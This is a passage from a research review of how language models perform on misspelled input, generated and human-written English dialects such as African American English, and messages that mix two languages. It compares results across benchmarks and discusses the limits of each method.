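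All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, which earlier research links to the use of wider context. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in their late layers. To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers switched them off in Gemma 2 and compared the result with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Gemma 2 model | Input | Intact | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
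|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2B | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9B | One typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27B | One typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The larger models coped better with the typo even before the typo neurons were switched off, and their performance fell less afterward. But in all three models, switching these neurons off hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text, so the neurons do more than correct spelling. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also handle general features of grammar and word structure.

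The evidence on attention heads is less convincing. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text, as one would expect if they were gathering context. Switching off the top 1.5% lowered the 2B model's accuracy on misspelled text from 86% to 75%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 80%. In the 27B model, however, switching off random heads reduced accuracy more, to 33%, compared with 67% for the typo heads.

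Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so an unlucky random choice of heads could explain that last result. Their method also can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

### Accuracy losses in open-weight models

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They added typos to the questions and passages at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, but left the task instructions unchanged.

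How much typos lowered scores depended heavily on the task. A 10% typo rate made almost no difference to the Qwen models on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The same rate lowered their average score on Belebele, a reading test, from just over 50% to about 45%. Maths scores fell more at higher rates. At a 40% rate, the Gemma models trained to follow instructions fell from about 48% to 33% on MGSM. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, so altered quantities can't explain this loss.

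One likely reason is that a maths problem usually gives each fact only once. Zhu and colleagues tested this with problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21 points, while doing so in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make the models more tolerant of typos. Zhao and colleagues tried zero, one, three and five examples. The Gemma and Qwen models improved with up to three, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled text stayed about the same. Training models to follow instructions also raised their scores without reducing that gap.

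Larger models were more robust in some families but not all. At a 10% rate, the relative drop for Gemma shrank from 9.9% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest. For Qwen, it was 5.7% in both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% in the middle one.

Languages also differed. The table gives the relative drop at a 10% rate, averaged over all tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
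|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English. This holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen's performance dropped less in German, French and Russian than in English. Some of the differences between languages may also arise because each was tested on a different set of tasks. The large drops in Hindi and Bengali for both multilingual families, Gemma and Qwen, are stronger evidence of a gap, and they mean that an English-only test could seriously understate the problem for users of other languages.

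Losses were much smaller on the French benchmark. Yu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on seven kinds of question with fixed answer options. Each question had a low-intensity version and a high-intensity version with the same errors plus more. Typos based on neighbouring keys on a French keyboard affected about 5% of the words in the low-intensity version and about 10% in the high-intensity version.

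High-intensity typos lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. Missing accents and apostrophes had a smaller effect. Averaged over all three kinds of change, the high-intensity loss was 0.6 to 1.8 points and was statistically significant for only two of the six models. Automatic text correction recovered some of the loss.

Most of the answers that typos changed from right to wrong were ones where the model had only narrowly preferred the correct option on clean text. This helps explain why a small average loss can still matter to users.

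The French test left out several things that make losses larger in other tests. It introduced errors at low rates and kept them out of the important words. It scored the model's probabilities for each option, so a badly formatted answer couldn't count as a mistake. None of its tasks required the model to write out a long solution.

A test can show how much misspellings hurt a model only if the model scores well above chance without them. In *LANTERN* (2026), another study of small open-weight models, typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but had no clear effect on the much harder GPQA. A model that is mostly guessing on GPQA has little accuracy to lose. Similarly, the smallest model in the Japanese study lost only 2 points when letters were replaced, but it started at 35% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

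### Frontier models

Older estimates of the damage from typos are still cited. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), for example, repeats an estimate that typos and grammatical errors lower performance by roughly 20% to 33%. That estimate comes from PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark that tested older models on adversarial prompts, so it doesn't measure how ordinary users' typos affect current models.

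In 2026 studies, stronger models still lost accuracy, though the size of the loss varied between studies. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives average accuracy on four English benchmarks of reading, common sense and maths, with one character altered in 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
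| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

These losses are surprisingly large compared with those in other studies. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%, and that even the most damaging word-level change lowered its average score by 6.5 points. The French study altered 10% of the words, as Zhu and colleagues did, and its typos lowered the scores of much weaker models by no more than about 4 points.

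Zhu and colleagues didn't protect the numbers in the maths problems from alteration, so altered numbers may account for some of GPT-5.4's loss. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the smaller models in the study also lost 7 to 12 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Still, the French and *Brittlebench* results make it doubtful that ordinary typos in a tenth of the words typically lower a frontier model's score by 9 to 15 points.

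It is also unclear whether reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning on, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less when Romanou and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of reasoning.

Typing errors also lower the accuracy of large models in other writing systems. Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes a whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in these letters lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 more than missing spaces did.

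### Typos in the instructions

Many of these tests misspell the question or passage and leave the instructions clean. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) instead changed the wording of a translation request and kept the language names and the text to be translated intact. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs with 500 passages each.

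Some of the researchers' changes to the prompts imitated misspellings, while others imitated the phrasing of people who speak English as a second language or write very casually. For each type of change, they calculated the correlation between translation quality and the altered prompt's similarity to the original.

| Change | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random character errors | Letters replaced at random | 0.77 |
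| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from English" | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | A combination of two other rows | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | "Trranslate ti from English" | 0.49 |
| Second-language phrasing with misspellings | A combination of two other rows | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | "Chinese version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Second-language phrasing | "Make this text in Chinese from English" | 0.18 |

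A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt moved further from the original, but it doesn't measure how far quality fell. The averages also hide differences between the four original prompts. Second-language phrasing improved the translations for one prompt, and common misspellings had no consistent effect for another.

The choice of original prompt affected translation quality more than most realistic errors did. A good prompt with a few mistakes could produce better translations than a weaker one without errors, and the best prompt for one model was sometimes the worst for another. People unsure of their English may therefore gain more from trying a different, shorter request than from correcting their grammar.

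For most models, the errors harmed instruction-following more than translation quality. The models added explanations, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language. This lowered automatic scores even where a person could easily have found a good translation in the reply. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

Models often produced a valid translation even when random errors had made the instructions unreadable to a person. The language names and the source text were still intact, and these were apparently enough to reveal the task.

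## Dialect transformations and their effect on accuracy

To turn Standard American English (SAE) into another variety of English, a program needs data on which grammatical features the variety has and how often people use them. Most researchers take this data from eWAVE, in which more than 80 linguists rated how common 235 grammatical features are in each of 77 varieties, from pervasive to absent. One feature is *it* in place of *there*, as in "It's some food in the fridge". eWAVE leaves out vocabulary and spelling, and it describes speech, so people may not use the same features when they type.

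### Three ways to produce a dialect version

*Multi-VALUE* implements 189 of these features as hand-written rules. It runs a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role, and each rule uses those labels to find and rewrite a particular structure. For example, the rule for dropping forms of *be* finds the *are* attached to an *-ing* verb in "You are only refunding one bottle" and deletes it, which gives "You only refunding one bottle".

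The eWAVE ratings determine how often each rule applies: always for a pervasive feature, 60% of the time for one that is neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for a rare one, and never for an absent one. Evaluators can override these settings. Chen and colleagues set the density of features to its maximum in their test of email agents and describe the result as a deliberate worst case.

Another method is to have a language model do the rewriting from a few examples. For each of five dialects, *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE and asked it to rewrite benchmark questions in that dialect. The model can change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar, but nobody controls which features it uses. *EnDive* then removed every version that was too similar to the original, which made the test harder but less representative, since dialect speakers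 also write many sentences that are close to SAE.

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has a model apply a dialect's features to a sentence one at a time, in random order. For each feature, the model follows a guideline that GPT-4 wrote. It checks whether the sentence contains the structure that the feature affects and, if so, makes the change. After each change, a third model checks whether the meaning is the same, and the program discards the change if it isn't. In one example, "There are 66 fish in the fish tank" first gets the plural "fishs" and then becomes "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank".

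*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) also applies grammar rules one by one, because even strong models revert to standard grammar when they receive all the rules together. It adds dialect vocabulary and spelling, and linguists who speak each variety chose and rated the rules.

The table shows one request converted into Irish English by each method. The parser and prompt versions are illustrations, and the last two are shortened from a comparison that Oh and colleagues published.

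| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original (SAE) | I'm trying to organize my linen closet better. Do you have any tips? |
| Parser rules | I'm trying to organize me linen closet better. Do ye have any tips? |
| Prompt with examples | I'm trying to sort out me hot press. Would ye have any tips at all? |
| One rule at a time (Trans-EnV) | I'm trying to organize me linen closet … more good. Thou have any tips …? |
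| One rule at a time, plus vocabulary and spelling (DialectLLM) | I'm trying to organise me hot press better … What tips ye have …? |

Irish annotators considered *thou* archaic. The same version also keeps the American "linen closet", which DialectLLM replaces with the Irish "hot press".

### Native speakers' judgements of generated dialect

A program can apply every rule correctly and still produce a sentence that no speaker would write. For *Multi-VALUE*, 72 native speakers of ten varieties compared about 19,000 sentences with their transformed versions and marked the changes that looked ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules that came up often enough to judge, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and all were right at least 81% of the time.

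Speakers accepted whole transformed questions less often than individual changes. In a set of reading-comprehension questions, they accepted 82.7% of the versions in Chicano English, a Spanish-influenced variety spoken in the United States, but only 66.1% of those in Indian English. The program makes more changes per sentence in Indian English, and the errors add up. If each change is right 90% of the time, a sentence with four changes is entirely right only about 66% of the time. The checks also covered dialects unevenly, since 29 of the annotators spoke Chicano English but only one spoke urban African American English (AAE), which later studies have used the program to generate.

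Native speakers rated 120 of the EnDive versions and gave them average scores of at least 6 out of 7 for meaning, fluency and style. However, Gupta and colleagues relied on language models to compare their versions with those of *Multi-VALUE*, and one of those models, GPT-4o, had written the EnDive versions.

Prompting a model to write in a dialect can work much less well when the dialect has little written text. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, asked GPT-4o-mini, the best of nine models they tried, for questions and answers in Bavarian, a German dialect without a standard spelling. In a sample of 100 pairs, 70% of the questions were in Standard German. The researchers also asked 76 dialect speakers to rate nine of the model's answers and one human-translated sentence on a scale from 0 to 3. The model's answers averaged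 1.1 for how dialectal they were and 1.4 for whether the speakers would say them themselves. The human translation scored 2.5 and 1.8. The 1.8 was modest partly because Bavarian varies by region, and people from the translator's own region rated the sentence higher.

Lee and colleagues didn't test whether their sentences sounded authentic. They chose three annotators for their proficiency in English rather than for speaking the dialects, and asked them only whether the model had followed the guideline and kept the meaning. The automatic meaning check had a precision of 83.6%, which implies that about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning.

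Some of the guidelines were faulty too. Oh and colleagues found one that was supposed to change only the tense of a verb, but its example also dropped "yesterday", turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". Models that followed it deleted time expressions from other sentences, which could make a maths problem unsolvable.

Even correct guidelines depend on eWAVE's ratings. When Oh and colleagues had their linguists rate the features again, the new ratings for users' messages agreed with eWAVE on only 34% of features. eWAVE isn't necessarily wrong about the rest, because it often describes the speech of a region, such as the southwest of England, while the linguists rated present-day usage in a whole country, and only a few people rated each variety. But a program that copies eWAVE's ratings will probably use many features more often than today's speakers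 do.

Oh and colleagues then had three other native speakers of each of six varieties compare DialectLLM's dialogues with ones from Trans-EnV. The speakers preferred DialectLLM in about 99% of comparisons. They complained about Trans-EnV's awkward grammar and praised DialectLLM's vocabulary and spelling, which Trans-EnV does not try to adapt. The result shows that DialectLLM is much better than Trans-EnV, but not that DialectLLM's messages would pass for those of real users.

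### Features that suit the user but not the assistant

Anyone who generates a whole conversation must also decide how the assistant should write. Earlier methods applied the same features to both the user and the assistant. Oh and colleagues asked their linguists separately which features an assistant should use, and these ratings agreed with eWAVE on only 16% of features. For some varieties, the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features.

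A feature that is common among speakers can be out of place in a written answer from a company's software. All the linguists said that people often use *like* as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that an assistant shouldn't use it that way. An assistant that copies every feature of a customer's speech can also come across as a caricature. Native speakers preferred replies that used only the approved features in 80.65% of comparisons, and replies with the full set of user features in 4.23%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites a similar finding that AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used.

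The assistant still has to understand the features it avoids. A British customer who orders "red pants", for example, wants underwear, not trousers. Oh and colleagues found that the best of the 17 models they tested identified the user's dialect in only about 70% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and labelled it American in nearly as many. These figures don't show how often a model would misunderstand a request, because mistaking Canadian for American English will often do no harm.

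### Questions that AAE speakers rewrote

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 benchmark questions on programming, maths, logic and planning. The writers had to keep all numbers, names and conditions but could otherwise reword the questions freely. In one maths problem, "He has applied for help from the school" became "He done ask the school fo' help". A second AAE speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

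When the models were not told to reason step by step, their average accuracy fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for some of the stronger models and also lists their results on the planning questions separately.

| Model | All, SAE | All, AAE | Planning, SAE | Planning, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
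| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 78.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 39.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 75.9% | 71.1% | 57.9% | 50.0% |

The planning questions ask for the shortest time needed to finish a job when some steps can run in parallel. They make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 80% of GPT-4o's loss. On the other questions combined, GPT-4o lost only about 3 points. Its loss on the planning questions shrank from 47 points to 10 when Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, and o1, which always reasons before it answers, lost less than 2 on them. Perhaps the casual wording led GPT-4o to answer without working through the problem. If so, newer models that reason by default should be less prone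 to this failure, although o1's smaller overall loss was still significant.

Some of the loss may have come from the rewriting. The writers also reworded the instructions about the format of the answer, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook an instruction to use a certain function name for a general remark. The rewriting also seems to have changed the meaning of at least one maths problem. The AAE version has "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday than on Saturday, which contradicts an earlier sentence. GPT-4o appears to have read the sentence as written, though Lin and colleagues treat its confusion as a reasoning error.

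The researchers also tested whether AAE lowers accuracy only because it is less familiar to the models. They added typos to the SAE questions until the text was at least as hard for three models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models still did worse on AAE than on the misspelled SAE, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the whole loss in accuracy.

### Questions that models rewrote

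In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate their AAE questions. Their prompt explained 11 grammatical features and gave examples of each. AAE speakers rated the model's output at about 8 out of 10 for realism, although the evaluation used sentences written by GPT-4, not exam questions. The researchers then converted 2,850 questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and 1,333 logic puzzles.

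All seven models did worse in AAE. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and maths. On the logic puzzles, it fell only from 63.8% to 62.0%.

The models also explained their answers more simply when the question was in AAE. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for SAE questions and 48.5 for AAE questions, and the other models' scores were 5 to 11 points higher for AAE. The AAE and SAE questions were supposed to have the same content, so the models were apparently adjusting the level of their answers to the user's dialect, although the simpler explanations weren't necessarily worse.

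The results of Gupta and colleagues are more erratic. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 on six of their twelve tasks.

| Task | SAE | AAE | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 81.7% | 54.8% | 88.4% | 51.6% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 73.6% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 63.6% |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 91.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
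| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 85.9% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 86.5% |

Most of the loss in maths accuracy disappeared when the model reasoned step by step, as with GPT-4o's planning answers. Other results are hard to attribute to the dialect. AAE is unlikely to have raised programming accuracy by 12 points, so something probably went wrong with the step-by-step SAE run. On WSC, the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, so guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy close to that suggests that some rewritten questions had lost the pronoun or the clue needed to interpret it.

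A similar problem affects the largest losses that Lee and colleagues report. They tested seven models on 18 dialects. On five of their six benchmarks, the dialects lowered a model's accuracy by no more than 3.4 points on average, but on WinoGrande the drop was 9 to 12 points. Each WinoGrande question has a blank and two possible nouns to fill it, and a single word often determines which is right, so a slight change in wording can remove the clue.

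Lee and colleagues also rewrote the questions in the English of second-language learners, partly by replacing advanced words with simpler ones. With the English of basic learners, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 91.1% to 44.6%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so failure to understand the English can't explain the result. Either the recorded answer was no longer correct for many of the rewritten questions, or the model often declined to choose.

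### Individual grammar rules

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used *Multi-VALUE* to apply dialect rules one at a time to find out which features cause the errors. The study also converted questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks into six full dialects. It left the answer options in Standard American English (SAE) and tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

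The reported losses of up to 20% cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE, so they include harmed pairs but not rescued ones. The worst case was Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English, where the model got 21.6% of those questions wrong. Yet its overall accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions was 34.1% in both varieties, so many of the changed answers were probably guesses. For GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the correct MMLU answers became wrong in AAE, but overall accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

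The overall figures can also mislead, because the SAE score covers all questions and the dialect score covers only those the program changed. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's largest apparent loss was 6.1 points, in Chicano English. But the program changed only 58% of the questions in that variety, and its changes turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones there than in any other variety. The questions it changed were probably harder to begin with.

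The effects of single rules varied widely. Dropping *the* rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase such as "in the fridge" to the start of the sentence lowered it for all three models. Pan and colleagues examined three damaging rules that several dialects share: *it* for *there*, a missing *be* before a noun, and *y'all* for *you*. In questions where one of these rules could apply, it accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy loss from the full dialect, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. Many questions contain nothing for these rules to change, so the three rules don't necessarily explain most of a dialect's total effect.

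Some of these rules can create ambiguity for a reader of SAE. "Is there a sequel?" becomes "Is it a sequel?", which sounds like a question about a particular film. A speaker of the dialect could usually work out the meaning from context. Even a harmless paraphrase would have turned some correct answers into wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues don't subtract that effect. Nine of the 20 rules with a significant effect occur in more than one dialect, so teaching models a few features, through extra training or dialect adapters, might help speakers of several dialects.

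### Human-written and generated dialect compared

Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between generated dialect and text written by dialect speakers. They used *Multi-VALUE* to add features of African American English (AAE) to their Standard American English questions at increasing densities, and tested five models. Accuracy generally fell as the density rose. But even at the maximum density, four of the models lost far less accuracy than they did on the versions written by AAE speakers. The fifth, a small model called Phi-3-Mini, lost more on the generated text.

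Applying grammar rules alone therefore probably understates the effect of these writers' AAE. But the writers also used everyday phrases, such as "wrap it up" where the original had "encode", added remarks to the reader and explained some tasks at greater length. One published sample also contains a typo, "tehn" for "then". The larger loss in accuracy reflects all these changes together.

In *Multi-VALUE*, however, the generated dialect lowered a model's score more than a version corrected by native speakers. RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 81.8 on a reading test in Standard American English, 76.1 on the generated Indian English version and 77.7 on the corrected one. The speakers removed the program's mistakes, but because they were editing its output rather than writing their own questions, they had little reason to add dialect features it had left out.

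Results for AAE versions of the same benchmark show how much the generator can matter.

| Benchmark | Who or what produced the AAE | Model | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Model, one rule at a time (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| MMLU | Parser rules (Pan and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | Prompted model (Zhou, Wan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 82.6% | 71.4% |
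| GSM8K | Model, one rule at a time (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | Prompted model (Gupta and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 60.9% |
| GSM8K | AAE speakers (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K | AAE speakers (Lin and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 94.7% |

The third row averages three groups of subjects. The studies used different models, prompts and samples, so only large differences are informative. Lin and colleagues used 150 GSM8K questions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy loss amounts to four questions.

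A strong model lost 29 points on maths problems that GPT-4o had rewritten in AAE, while two others lost little or nothing on problems that AAE speakers had rewritten. Generated dialect can evidently understate the harm, because rule-based rewriting tends to change too little, or overstate it, because a prompted model may change the question. A loss of 10 points or more on generated dialect is therefore only weak evidence that the model handles the dialect badly until speakers have checked that the questions still have the same answers.

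### Real AAE conversations

All these tests measure how well models understand questions in a dialect. As *DiaLLM* (2026) points out, they don't test whether a model can write in the dialect, which it would need to do to simulate a user. They also use single questions rather than conversations. One exception is M-MD3, a benchmark built from real dialogues in American and Indian English. According to a summary in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), models were consistently worse at working out a target word from the Indian English dialogues than from the American ones.

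De Timmerman and colleagues tested recognition and writing on real speech. They drew 100 excerpts from CORAAL, a public collection of interviews with AAE speakers from several U.S. regions. People often speak more formally to a stranger, so the researchers used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. Each excerpt had five turns, and the researchers held back the turn that followed. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running Gemini with its reasoning mode on and off.

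In the first task, the models had to detect five features of AAE, such as a missing form of *be* ("she fun") and *be* for a habit ("he be walking to school"). A linguist had already marked these features by hand. Gemini with reasoning reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means it found every feature and raised no false alarms. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. These two also found most of the features but reported many that weren't there.

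For the second task, the models played the original speaker and wrote that person's next turn in the conversation. The prompt contained the five earlier turns and a one-line summary of what the speaker went on to talk about, but no mention of dialect. Each model wrote 50 versions per excerpt, and a separate program checked them for the same five features. It found at least one feature in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns and in 14% of the real ones. Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at recognising AAE, produced the least of it.

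The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 100 real turns, the speakers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The summaries were in standard English, which may have biased the models towards it. One linguist did all the hand-marking and judged how natural the generated turns sounded, and no annotators were AAE speakers.

The models were playing the interviewees rather than an assistant talking to them, so the result bears more directly on simulated users, although De Timmerman and colleagues interpret it as a failure to adapt to AAE-speaking users. Even with five turns of real AAE to imitate, the models usually wrote something closer to standard English. An evaluator who relies on earlier messages to keep a simulated customer speaking AAE may therefore test a much weaker form of the dialect than intended.

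De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which models explicitly told to match a speaker's dialect produced more stereotypes and understood the speaker less well.

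## Messages that mix two languages

A Hindi speaker who wants to cancel tomorrow's flight might type "Mujhe kal ki flight cancel karni hai", which has five Hindi words and two English ones. Sterner and Teufel (2025) explain in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* that bilingual people switch languages because a word from the other language is quicker, more precise or funnier. In many communities, mixing languages is the usual way to talk.

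People also adapt to the person or program they are talking to. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) had Spanish speakers in the United States exchange map directions with a GPT-4 chatbot. When the bot wrote in Spanish, the participants produced 17 mixed noun phrases such as "el fork". When the bot used such phrases, they produced at least 58 in each version of the experiment.

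The flight request switches languages within a sentence. A user can also switch between sentences, for example by pasting in an English email and asking in Korean for corrections. Each sentence then uses only one language, but the assistant still has to work out which language to answer in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 Korean-English conversations from WildChat and found that only 45 specified the language of the reply. They also tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models replied in the language that native speakers expected for 61% to 86% of questions with switches inside a sentence, and for 58% to 68% of prompts whose instruction and content were in different languages. When the prompt named the language, the models almost always used it, so they were able to write it. A test that scores only the content of an answer would miss replies in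 the wrong language.

### How the two grammars fit together

Many generators rely on the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix-language account, in which one language, the matrix language, supplies the word order, endings and most of the small grammatical words. The other, the embedded language, supplies mostly content words such as nouns and verbs. In the flight request, Hindi is the matrix language. The verb comes at the end, and "ki" and "karni" have the feminine forms that Hindi requires with "flight". English supplies only "flight" and "cancel".

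Another theory, the equivalence constraint, predicts that people switch at points where the grammars of both languages are compatible. Neither theory explains every switch bilinguals make, but both give a program rules to follow.

### Three ways to obtain mixed messages

The simplest way to generate mixed-language messages is to replace words using a dictionary. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) started with Hindi passages and questions and aimed to replace 40% of the content words with English translations. The program left pronouns, conjunctions and other function words unchanged, and the share it replaced depended on which words the dictionary contained. Given the all-Hindi request "Mujhe kal ki udaan radd karni hai", such a program could turn "udaan" into "flight" and "radd" into "cancel". It could also mistranslate "kal" as "yesterday" when the user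 means "tomorrow", because the word has both meanings.

A language model can use the context to avoid that mistake. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of workplace speech, gives GPT-5 the same request in Canadian French and in English. GPT-5 plays a bilingual employee and writes the sentence it would say aloud to a coworker or helpdesk agent. Because it receives both versions, it doesn't have to translate.

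When a model generates mixed-language text, the wording of the prompt affects the result. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite factual questions as a mix of English and one of twelve other languages, using four different instructions. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewritten questions for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

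| Instruction to the generator | Naturalness | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

The scores behind these averages varied widely by language. With the best instruction, the Hindi mixtures scored 4.93 for naturalness, while those in Toba Batak, a language spoken in Indonesia, scored 2.70.

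The third method is to have bilingual people write the text. For *PINGPONG*, Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) put groups of two to four fluent speakers in an online chat for 15 minutes, gave them a topic and encouraged them to mix languages whenever it felt natural. The researchers collected 100 conversations, with no clean versions, in each of five language combinations, two of which mix Indonesian and English with a third language.

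For *CS-Sum*, Suresh, Surana and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to rewrite existing English dialogues in a mixture of English and Mandarin, Tamil or Malay. Each mixed dialogue therefore has an English version for comparison, though the English may have influenced the writers' phrasing. The researchers also had Gemini convert other dialogues from the same collections. Its switching patterns were close to the human ones for Tamil and Malay but far from them for Mandarin, so a generator that works for one language pair needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

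### Scripts and romanised spelling

The flight request can also appear as "मुझे कल की flight cancel करनी है", with the Hindi words in their own script. Many people find it easier to type Hindi in Roman letters. Hindi has no standard spelling in Roman letters, so another customer might write "Muje kal ki flight cancel krni h". An evaluator who compares this message with an English one is testing the language, the script and the spelling at once.

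Romanised words can also look like English ones. A sample from *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of romanised Indian languages mixed with English, ends in "daftar mein the", which means "were in the office". Here "the" is Hindi for "were".

Software that converts text to Roman letters can introduce errors. In one of the benchmark's published Tamil samples, the word for "question", which people usually write as "kelvi", appears as "ghelvi". A model that misreads such a word may still understand what Tamil speakers type.

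Winata and colleagues compared native and Roman scripts for four Indian languages and found that neither consistently produced higher scores. GPT-4.1's scores differed by less than 1 point between scripts in every language. Romanising the Marathi questions lowered the score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, from 23.1 to 18.4, while romanising the Bengali questions raised the score of the smaller Gemma 3 12B from 7.4 to 9.7. Script also affects how natural a message looks. When the generator was told to switch languages naturally, speakers rated the naturalness of Urdu-English questions at 2.73 in Urdu script and 4.17 in Roman letters.

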